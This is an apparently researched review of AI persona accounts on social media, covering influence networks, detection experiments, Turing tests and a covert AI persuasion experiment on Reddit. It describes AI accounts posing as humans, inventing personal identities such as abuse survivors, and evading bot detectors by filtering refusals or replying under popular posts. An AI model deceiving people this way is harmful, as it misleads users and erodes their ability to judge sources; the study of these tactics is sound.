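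*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, takes these results as evidence that emotions and wording can spread from bots to people who know the bots are simple scripts. The evidence on tone is stronger than the evidence on wording, because the bot could not have been matching anyone's mood. But the effect is small, and cheerful quotations may attract replies from people who are already cheerful instead of cheering anyone up. Replies may share words with the quotations partly because everyone was discussing the same series. Ma and Lalor did not compare the replies with randomly paired quotations, which would have shown how much overlap to expect by chance.

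### How far this applies to hidden AI accounts

If the Reddit correlations are even partly causal, bots can do harm even when they are open about being bots. Users could usually tell that these accounts were bots. Some did hide it, but the site's informal guide for bot makers, the "Bottiquette", encourages them to put "bot" in the account's name. Because the bots were usually recognizable, the study cannot measure the effect of deception, which would require comparing accounts that do the same thing and differ only in whether they admit to being bots.

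*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) compared awards from an open bot with awards from what looked like an ordinary person's account. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave awards worth a dollar to relatively inexperienced users in 12 subreddits. Some recipients got a message that began "I'm a bot, beep boop", and others got one that began "Hi, Reddit stranger". The researchers ran both accounts, so the supposed person was in effect a covert bot. The message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral sense, or said that the post had won a lottery. The experiment had 2,442 observations, including a control group that received nothing.

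Recipients were more likely to reply to the apparent person than to the bot, but neither type of account led them to post more than the control group did. Recipients of a lottery award from the bot wrote fewer and shorter contributions over the next 12 hours than people who had received no award. Oda and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so that last result may be due to chance. The experiment suggests that people reply more to accounts that look human, but it tested only a single scripted message, with no attempt to continue the conversation. Six months in, Reddit shadowbanned two of the accounts that posed as people, hiding their activity from other users without telling them. The site had by then become stricter about bots, after other researchers' covert experiment with AI accounts in 2024–25.

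A study of CommentRobot, an open AI bot on the Chinese social network Weibo, tests part of what changes when language models make bots more fluent. The bot comments on users' posts when they mention it. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* describes an analysis of over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024. Posts the bot commented on drew more engagement, often between people rather than with the bot, but users did not post more overall afterwards. This resembles the Reddit finding that reflexive bots bring more people into contact. The study does not show what happens when a bot can sustain an exchange, because CommentRobot did not answer replies to its comments until Weibo added that feature in March 2024.

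Reddit's open bots have changed since the data ended in 2019. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) traced 3,389 accounts that users had recognised and rated as bots. The number of active bots peaked during the pandemic and began to fall in early 2022. AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation bot, is now roughly ten times as active as all the others combined. In 2020 and 2021, a few groups of open bots ran on GPT-2, an early language model, mostly in subreddits where bots imitated Reddit users for fun. Sun and colleagues caution that having fewer recognised bots does not necessarily mean there is less automation, since users may no longer recognise accounts that run on newer models.

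Unrecognised AI accounts would also distort the measures that Safadi, Lalor and Berente used. If Ana exchanges ten messages with an AI persona called Ben, a researcher who takes Ben for a person will record an exchange between two people. Direct reciprocity would then appear to rise even if Ana was talking to fewer people than before. This error was probably small in the data up to 2019, because few bots could have sustained a conversation then.

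## Networks of AI persona accounts that have been found

Operators were using language models to run covert accounts on Twitter by 2023, four years after the Reddit records end. Researchers, governments and companies have since exposed several such networks. Like the operations that Anthropic reported, most of the networks described below drew little attention from real people.

### fox8, a commercial network on Twitter

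OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT used to refuse forbidden requests with stock phrases such as "as an AI language model", so an operator who posted its output unchecked could post a refusal too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase in posts from October 2022 to April 2023. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, but most of these accounts were not bots. In a sample of 100 accounts that they checked by hand, 76% probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers.

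Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 accounts that kept linking to the same three websites, and named the network "fox8" after one of them. The sites posed as news outlets, took all their articles from real ones and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three web addresses were registered within two days in February 2023, with the owner's name hidden.

The purpose appears to have been marketing. Most of the accounts' most-shared hashtags concerned cryptocurrency, as did most of the outside accounts they promoted. Only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to the three websites. Many accounts also posted selfies stolen from Instagram and elsewhere, which made them look like real people. On average, 26% of an account's tweets were original posts, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. This mix varied much more among human accounts, and Yang and Menczer suspect that a single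 program selected each bot's next action using fixed probabilities.

ChatGPT wrote posts and replies for the fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer sorted 1,205 tweets in which the accounts revealed that they were using AI. In 980 of them (81%), ChatGPT had refused to write something harmful. Another 148 (12%) came from requests it could not carry out, such as reading a tweet it was supposed to answer, which suggests that the operator wanted the bots to converse. Harmless requests rarely produce refusals, so the large share of refusals in this sample does not mean that most of fox8's output was hateful.

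The accounts had 74 followers on average, and about 14 of those were other fox8 accounts. A reply was about 12 times as likely between two fox8 accounts as between two accounts in a comparison group that had posted the same phrase. So some of the network's visible engagement came from its own accounts. Botometer, a widely used bot-detection program, classified nearly all of the fox8 accounts as human. Yang and Menczer did not measure how many people read the posts or visited the websites, or report what happened to the accounts.

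The fox8 network may have been larger than 1,140 accounts, because the count would leave out any that never posted the phrase. Of the 9,112 accounts that had posted it, 7,972 were not part of fox8 and made up the comparison group. The remaining 1,140 match the size of the known network, so every known fox8 account had posted the phrase at least once.

### A Russian bot farm of 968 accounts

On 9 July 2024 the US government announced that it had searched 968 X accounts and seized two internet domains belonging to a Russian operation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) describes the accounts as fictitious people, many supposedly American, who promoted the Russian government's aims.

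Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* uses the court documents to explain who ran the network. In early 2022 a senior employee of RT, a Russian state news organisation, proposed a bot farm that would reach people beyond RT's normal broadcasts. A colleague began building it that April. The following year an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, recruited both of them into a "private intelligence organization" he had created with the Kremlin's approval.

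Russian state-sponsored media used software called Meliorator to create persona accounts. According to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an operator chose a type of person, and the software filled in the rest, including a location, political views and a biography. Some accounts had full profiles with AI-generated photographs and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. A third group, built from data gathered online, attracted followers and repeated disinformation from elsewhere.

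Meliorator could tailor a message's topic and framing to the persona. It could also answer private messages but generally did not, because that would have required replies in real time. AI therefore helped mainly with inventing people in large numbers, and much less with the conversation that sets newer persona accounts apart from older covert bots.

The court documents cite only two of the network's posts. Both contained videos of President Putin defending Russia's position on Ukraine, and one came from an account with 23 followers. The FBI gave no figures for the reach of the other accounts, but Talking Points Memo took the documents to describe a scattershot effort with little influence.

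The FBI learned of these accounts through a tip from an unnamed US government agency, whereas fox8's accounts had given themselves away. The FBI then obtained the accounts' email addresses from X, and investigators followed a chain of recovery addresses to a phone number belonging to one of the two RT employees. X suspended the accounts that were still active.

### Fake journalists in an Iranian campaign

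On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to an Iranian influence campaign, which it calls "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators had invented seven journalists and offered their articles, mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, to online publications. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles from the campaign appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

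ChatGPT improved the articles and drafted the pitches to editors. It also wrote batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies. The articles were more likely to find readers because one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure does not measure how many people read the fake journalists' work.

The outlets applied different levels of scrutiny. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff. According to NBC News, the Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. It later took down their author pages. The Daily Kos posts were still up when NPR reported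 the story.

OpenAI could not identify the operators but thought they looked like a company running influence campaigns for hire. Observers differ on how much AI helped them. OpenAI found that the Iranian campaign and a Russian one in the same report closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have found harder to produce a few years ago. Both views can be right, because the tactic of inventing journalists is old, but writing convincingly in a foreign language used to require a skilled person.

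An operation can resume after a ban from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iran-linked group that returned after OpenAI first disrupted it in August 2024. The group used ChatGPT to write short comments in English and Spanish, and accounts posing as residents of the target countries posted them on X.

### The Chinese accounts that X reported

On 27 August 2026 X announced it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. About 200 of them had posted "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy in the United States. The posts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the power grid, and some included cartoons of data centre owners getting rich while consumers paid. X said it had suspended the accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about the operators,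 their ties to China, the reach of the posts or what the rest of the 200,000 accounts were doing.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill looked for the posts in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended X accounts, using an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

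His check covered less than a third of the 200 accounts and relied on one hashtag, so other accounts may have drawn more engagement. Still, it is the only evidence on engagement in this case, and it suggests that X had stopped these accounts months before it announced them. X's announcement received 3.2 million views. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) made a stronger claim than X, which had said only that the posts could manipulate the debate.

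It is also unclear whether these were AI persona accounts. Some of the cartoons were AI-generated, but most of the posts Linvill found were links, which a simple program can share. Several of the links were to local news about an electricity auction. The accounts may have been older-style covert bots with AI-generated pictures.

OpenAI had reported a similar campaign in June 2026. *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* (James, 2026) reports that its operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to make comic strips about prices in electricity capacity auctions. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, OpenAI placed the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far influence campaigns spread. That category is for campaigns that stay on a single platform. Most of the posts on X got little or no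 engagement. The common subject suggests that OpenAI and X may have found parts of the same operation, but neither company has established this.

### From mutual boosting to comments under popular posts

fox8's accounts followed and answered one another, which made them look popular but also helped to link them together. Newer fake accounts may do less of this. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, include a comparison by Cyabra, a company that sells detection of fake accounts. Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with others from 2024–2025, which it had collected on X, Facebook, TikTok and the Russian network VKontakte.

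The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages, added hashtags and interacted with other fake accounts. This produced many posts but often failed to reach real users. The newer accounts interacted less with one another and relied less on hashtags. They commented more often under posts by influencers, journalists and public figures, and their comments fitted the tone and topic of the post.

The change makes sense if the operator wants real readers. An account with 50 followers, most of them bots, has almost no audience for its own posts. If it comments under a journalist's post that 100,000 people see, and even 1% of them read the comment, it reaches 1,000 people. The comment has to suit the conversation, though, and a language model makes that much easier.

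Linvill and colleagues at Clemson found the same tactic in a network of AI accounts on X that mostly supported Republicans. According to *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, an NBC News story republished by Reader Supported News, the accounts generally had few followers but often replied to more popular users who were discussing politics. This supports Cyabra's description of the tactic, but not its claim that fake accounts in general have changed.

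Some operators who use language models still have their accounts boost one another, as earlier bot networks did. In an operation that OpenAI calls "Sneer Review", one account would post a comment on TikTok or X and others would reply, apparently to make the discussion look genuine. ChatGPT wrote both the comments and the replies.

Cyabra's comparison has other weaknesses. It gives the direction of each change but no figures for its size. Cyabra's system is proprietary and its own analysts reviewed the results, so outsiders cannot check which accounts it judged to be fake, or why. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that fake accounts are becoming harder to spot. Even if every judgement were correct, a change in Cyabra's methods could look like a change in the accounts. For example, if its newer software were better at finding bots that comment under popular posts, it would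 find more of them in recent data even if they had not become more common.

The same limits apply to Cyabra's main example, an analysis of 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025. Cyabra judged about 800 of them (22%) to be inauthentic. These profiles deflected blame from Russia, undermined trust in Poland's leaders and played down the incident. They used AI-generated pictures and believable local names, and some posed as media professionals. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues do not report who ran them, how much engagement they got or whether the platforms removed them.

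### Why the known cases are not typical

Someone had to notice each of these networks, and every way of noticing them misses certain kinds of operator.

| Network | What exposed it | What the same method would miss |
|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Published refusals, then shared links | Operators who filter out refusals or use a model that does not refuse |
| RT's accounts | A government tip, then email records | Networks that no government agency is investigating |
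| Iranian journalists | OpenAI's view of its own users' activity | Operators who use another company's model or run one themselves |
| Chinese accounts on X | An investigation by X's safety team | Accounts on platforms that do not investigate or do not publish what they find |
| Accounts discussing the drones in Poland | Cyabra's software, applied to one subject | Accounts that the software takes for people, and accounts active on other subjects |

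fox8 is the plainest example. A filter that blocked any post containing "as an AI language model" would have hidden every account that Yang and Menczer found, and such a filter takes a few lines of code. They expected later operators to add one. Researchers who study only the accounts that slipped will therefore tend to overestimate how careless operators are.

The cases probably also understate how much engagement AI persona accounts can get, because an account suspended after three posts has no time to build an audience. But they could instead overstate it, because popular accounts attract more complaints and more attention from journalists, so a successful network may be more likely to get caught than one that nobody reads. The known cases don't show which effect is stronger.

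Which networks become public also depends on who is looking for them. Yang and Menczer relied on free access to Twitter's data, which the company ended for researchers in 2023, and they warned that it might become impossible to repeat their work or find new networks in the same way. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes X's August announcement as its first public takedown in years. She argues that political attacks on research into foreign influence have damaged the collective ability to understand it. If so, a low number of reported networks in a given year may reflect a lack of searching.

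### How common such accounts are

The available figures differ greatly, partly because they measure different things. One is a share of the accounts in a random sample, another is a share of the people discussing one event, and others are counts of accounts that a government or company is said to control.

Yang and Menczer took a random sample of accounts that had tweeted in the second week of May 2023 and analysed the 1,986 that had usable English posts. They flagged 815 of these, or 41%, using an OpenAI program that scores how likely a text is to come from AI. They then checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the errors came from people who had posted only one or two very short tweets, since even "thank you" and "amen" scored highly. Yang and Menczer concluded that bots running on language models were still rare on Twitter.

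A simple formula shows how such a test can go wrong. Let p be the true share of AI accounts, d the detection rate and f the share of human accounts that the program wrongly flags. The share it flags in total, q, is then:

> q = d·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives:

> p = (q − f) / (d − f)

The program flagged 41% of accounts in the Twitter sample (q = 0.41). If it caught 95% of AI accounts and wrongly flagged 35% of humans, the true share of AI accounts would be about 10%. If it wrongly flagged 40% of humans, the true share would be about 2%, and at 41% it would be almost zero. These error rates are invented, but when AI accounts are rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the estimate severalfold.

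The formula also applies to Cyabra's figure of 22%. That figure would be correct if Cyabra's system made no errors, but if the system caught every fake profile and wrongly flagged one real person in ten, the true share would be about 13%. The figure also covers all inauthentic profiles, not only those that use AI.

Even a correct figure for the drone incident would be weak evidence about a whole platform, because operators concentrate on subjects they care about. Cyabra itself described 22% as far above typical levels. In Ng and Carley's data, the share of bots around the US elections was about twice the average. A study of a contested subject will usually find a higher share than a random sample would.

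Other counts cover automated accounts without showing how many involve AI. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) analysed 3,634 automated accounts that spread pro-Russian propaganda in Telegram channels used by Ukrainians under occupation. According to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026), Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said in January 2026 that the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts on X. This is the largest figure, but he was explaining how the government flooded search results with pornography during political unrest, and that doesn't require each account to pass as a real person.

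A network can be large without using language models. Zhang notes that Twitter disclosed a Chinese network of about 200,000 spam-heavy accounts in August 2019, the same size as the one X announced seven years later. Counts of removed accounts, such as the 42,000 chatbot accounts X has removed, depend on both how hard a company searches and how many accounts exist.

The low cost of running AI personas is a reason to expect that they have become more common since 2023. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues connected ChatGPT and an image generator to fake accounts they had set up on seven platforms. Once they had written the instructions, the system created and published posts without further human help. The posts included pictures of an invented character who looked the same on every platform. They estimated that €10 would buy thousands of AI images or hundreds of videos. A small team can therefore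 run AI personas cheaply, though the experiment doesn't show how many teams do.

None of these figures is an estimate of the share of a whole platform's accounts that are AI personas today. To estimate that share, researchers would need a random sample of active accounts and a detector whose error rates they had measured on current AI personas. Measuring those rates requires accounts known to be fake. If researchers use only accounts from networks already caught, they will learn how well the detector finds the more careless operators, and will probably underestimate how many accounts run by more careful operators it misses.

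## Experiments on whether people can tell AI accounts from human ones

*LLMs Among Us* (2024), by Kristina Radivojevic, Nicholas Clark and Paul Brenner of the University of Notre Dame, tested whether people could recognize AI accounts they talked to. People and LLM bots discussed world politics on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter, in three rounds of four days each. After each round, the human participants judged which accounts were bots. They knew that some were, but 58% of their answers were wrong.

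### Two experiments from 2024

The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* involved 36 human participants and 30 bot accounts. The bots used ten personas and ran on a different model in each round: GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat or Claude 2. The persona affected participants' answers much more than the model did. Two of the personas that participants detected least were organised, strategic women who shared their political opinions.

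The participants classified 42% of the accounts correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, whatever the mix of accounts. If the 36 people were spread evenly over the rounds, each of them judged 10 bots and 11 other people, so always answering "human" would have scored 52% and always answering "bot" 48%.

With so few participants, some of that gap may be due to chance. The design may also have misled people. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* that the human participants had to play personas too, so they may have sounded less natural than usual. The participants also seem to have overlooked how much more the bots posted. The bots wrote 2,566 posts (about 86 each) and the people wrote 459 (about 13 each), so marking the busiest accounts as bots would probably have worked better.

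Radivojevic and colleagues then showed replies from these discussions to 1,095 new people, who clicked on the ones they thought came from bots. They too were right 42% of the time. This supports the first result less than it seems to, because the score depends heavily on how readily people clicked. Any reply left unclicked counted as a "human" answer. If 85% of the replies came from bots, as in the full set of posts, someone who clicked nothing would have scored 15%, and someone who clicked everything would have scored 85%.

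*Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes 20-minute sessions on another private Mastodon server, in which college students discussed an invented ballot measure to ban children under 13 from social media. Each session typically included five GPT-4 bots, which opposed the measure with false claims, and five members of the research team, who supported it with true ones. The students did not seem aware of the bots, and those who tried to pick them out afterwards were mostly wrong. The sample was small, and the paper gives no error rate.

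Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Their main value today is historical.

### Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass as a person in a typed conversation. *Human or Not?* (2023) turned the idea into an online game with two-minute chats. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, and in 60% of those where the partner was a bot. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges had five minutes per chat and took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time.

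For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen used a stricter design. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes chose which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, played 1,023 games. The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the AI as the person. Random guessing would give 50%.

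| AI system | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score suggests the judges were paying attention. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, they did worse than chance, so they must have had a mistaken idea of how a person would write.

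The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. All the models were told to convince the judge that they were human, but only the persona versions also got this description. Operators of AI persona accounts write such descriptions anyway, so the persona versions' higher figures are more relevant. Jones and Bergen had also tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the most successful, which an operator can do too.

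Judges made small talk in 61% of games. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful. Judges did best when they said something strange or told the other party to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. Knowing more about language models or using chatbots more often did not consistently help.

### What programs find and people miss

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 786 participants. Unlike the judge in a Turing test, who is looking for a machine, they were told only that they would work with other participants. Groups of three spent ten minutes on a task in a text chat, and in many groups one or two members were AI. The AI was instructed to use casual language, include occasional imperfections and not admit to being artificial.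 Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate as human or AI, or said they were not sure.

They labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, and 28% of the human ones. Yan and colleagues summarise this with a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of AI teammates that people called AI, F is the share of human teammates that they called AI, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. d′ is zero if people are as likely to call a human teammate AI as they are to call an AI teammate AI. Here it was 0.12, which is not reliably different from zero.

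Yan and colleagues trained a program to pick out the AI from the wording and timing of chat messages, and tested it on groups it had not seen. In groups with two people and one AI, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It did just as well from the wording alone. The AI teammates used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than the people did.

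People tended to suspect that teammates who answered quickly were AI, but across all the groups, AI teammates, if anything, replied more slowly. People also rated AI teammates slightly lower than human ones for humanness, at 5.1 against 5.4 on a seven-point scale. They may have sensed some difference but been unable to use it to answer correctly.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a program to tell these from human replies, in sets with equal numbers of each. When the models had only a description of the user, the program was right at least 85% of the time. Giving the models ten of the user's real replies and some related earlier posts made their writing harder to detect. With the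 methods that made detection hardest, the program was right 70–80% of the time.

The remaining differences included average word length, emotional tone and toxicity. Few readers would notice words that averaged a fraction of a letter longer than usual, but a program can measure this over thousands of replies. Anyone can download all nine models tested, and eight of them were small. The study therefore provides little evidence about how detectable the best commercial models are.

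### Why the results disagree

The programs in both studies were trained on examples labeled with the correct answers. People on social media lack this advantage because they almost never find out whether their suspicions were right. The same AI models were also used in training and testing, and an unfamiliar model would probably be harder to detect.

The experiments on people disagree partly because they gave the models different instructions. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed 203 people real Reddit discussions next to AI versions on the same topics, written by models without a persona. Participants identified the real discussion 61% of the time, a much better result than those for GPT-4.5 with a persona. Jones and Bergen's judges did almost the same when they faced GPT-4.5 or Llama 3.1 without a persona, and were right 62–64% of the time. Against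 GPT-4o without a persona they were right 79% of the time, so the choice of model matters too.

Bouleimen and colleagues asked the 58 people who scored at least 80% how they had spotted the AI. Nearly half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. But most of the 58 may have had no special skill, because each person made only about six judgements. If all 203 participants had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about 50 would have scored at least 80% by luck.

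Pictures can make AI posts much easier to identify. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), d′ was 0.87 for social media posts with text alone and 2.83 for posts with text and pictures. Someone who sees equal numbers of AI and human posts and doesn't lean towards either answer would be right about 67% of the time with text alone and 92% with pictures added. The d′ of 0.12 from the group chats corresponds to 52%. A mismatch between text and picture was a leading clue. Better image generators may have made that clue less useful since, but an AI persona account that posts pictures still gives people more to examine than one that only comments.

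Seeing more posts from an account should also help readers judge it, at least in theory. Suppose a reader has a 60% chance of judging any one post correctly. If they judged 21 posts from the same account separately and went with the majority, they would be right about 83% of the time. This assumes the errors are independent, which they often aren't. A person who writes formally may look like an AI in every post, and reading more would only make the reader more confident in the wrong answer.

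The experiments offer little sign that reading more text helps people tell AI from humans. Four days of posts did not help the Notre Dame participants. Bouleimen and colleagues found no clear benefit from longer discussions, but those discussions combined comments from several accounts. No participants in these experiments saw months of posts from one account, which might reveal contradictions in its life story.

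### People mistaken for bots

People also mistake other people for AI. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges took real people for machines 33% of the time. In the group chats, participants took 28% of their human teammates for AI and were unsure about another 17%.

Such errors matter more when AI accounts are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 accounts are AI personas, and that users judge them as accurately as Yan and colleagues' participants did. The users would label about 6 of the AI accounts and about 270 of the human accounts as AI. Only about 2% of the accounts they labeled AI would actually be AI, barely more than the share among all 1,000.

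Public accusations may be even less informative, since they are often just insults. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) found that people on Twitter mostly used the word "bot" to deny that the person they were talking to was human. They warn against using such accusations to train detection programs. These programs also mistake people for bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) found that humans ran 116 of 121 sampled accounts that an earlier study had counted as bots.

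People seem to be more careful when they act on their suspicions privately. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed about 1.2 million checks that members of the public made with Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023. The typical account they checked was almost four years old, about twice the age of a typical active account, and had nearly four times as many followers. Automatically generated names, often taken as a sign of a bot, were only slightly more common among the checked accounts (9.6% against 8.8%). People often checked an account when it was posting more than usual, so they may have been reacting to its behaviour.

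Accounts that several people checked had higher bot scores, and X was more likely to suspend them. An experiment with known bots also suggests that agreement between users helps identify bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a five-day test on an imitation social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned through trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding a detection program. Each day, participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots.

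Of the accounts that received one report, 47% were bots. The share rose to 63% with two reports and 86% with four, though only seven accounts received exactly four. But no one reported 38 of the 80 bots. The counts also imply that participants reported about 35 of the 225 human accounts, or 16%. Only 86 of those 225 people took an active part, so the rate among them was probably higher.

Participants did not get better at finding bots over the five days. They made five reports on the first day, all wrong, and their accuracy stayed level from the second day on. Nobody told them which reports were correct, and real platforms usually don't tell users either.

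### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments told people to look for AI, which ordinary users are not told to do. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI-generated media, which typically asks people to judge a fixed set of items. A warning makes people more willing to answer "AI", so they may catch more AI accounts but also mistake more people for AI, without getting any better at telling the two apart. Laboratory detection rates therefore probably overstate how often users notice AI accounts in everyday use.

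Even Yan and colleagues, who gave participants no warning about AI, had to ask about it at the end, and some participants may have suspected nothing until they saw the question. The Botometer records avoid this problem, but they cover only people suspicious enough to use the tool, on average 218 a day.

Laboratory tasks also remove some of the information that could help people recognize an AI account. On a real platform, a user can look through an account's old posts, see who follows it or ask friends what they think. Someone who has followed an account for a year may notice a sudden change in its style. But most people have little reason to investigate a stranger's comment, and many will read it for only a few seconds. Researchers secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview in 2024–25, and users, who had not been told to look for bots, failed to notice them.

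## What hidden AI accounts do to users and platforms

The AI accounts on r/changemyview belonged to researchers from the University of Zurich, who ran them from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling Reddit, the forum's moderators or its users. The researchers knew which accounts were theirs and recorded how people responded, so their experiment provides more evidence about the effects of hidden AI accounts than most of the networks that outsiders have uncovered. But it couldn't show what the concealment added, because all of its accounts were covert. Other experiments have varied what people know about the author to measure that effect.

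### The experiment on r/changemyview

People post an opinion on r/changemyview and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to any reply that at least partly changes their view. The researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' draft paper, reports that the accounts also gained over 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

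The software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the others at random to one of three conditions. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose one in knockout rounds. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and an account posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

| Condition | What the model used | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
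|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post, plus its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 past posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | | 3% | 2–3% |

Guessing people's personal details made little or no difference. The community-aligned condition, a rare field test of training on audience approval, did worst of the three. The training may not be the reason, because this condition used a single model while the other two used several.

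The gap between AI and human commenters partly reflects effort, because the human figure covers all direct replies to a post, however hasty, while each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts. The personalised AI comments still had a higher success rate than about 98% of the forum's most experienced commenters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar advantage over skilled human persuaders.

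The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the percentages in the table come from the 478 that were not later deleted. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, which is lower than the rate for any of the three conditions but still more than twice the human rate. Some comments may have had no chance of a delta, because Reddit had hidden the accounts that posted them.

A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion. Someone can award one for a small concession, and it doesn't show whether they still held the new view a week later. People on this forum have asked to hear the other side, which few people on social media do. The researchers wanted to persuade, not to attract attention, so the experiment shows little about what an account optimised for engagement would post.

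### Invented lives and hidden accounts

Many of the accounts invented personal experience to support their arguments. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third an employee of a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder also mentions one that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. A researcher had reviewed all of these comments before they appeared, but this did not keep out the false testimony.

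Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. They found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or a nationality, and that 64.7% appealed to personal experience. A language model coded the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed found no systematic errors in the 100 identity judgements they checked. They studied only the text, so their results don't show whether the invented identities won more deltas.

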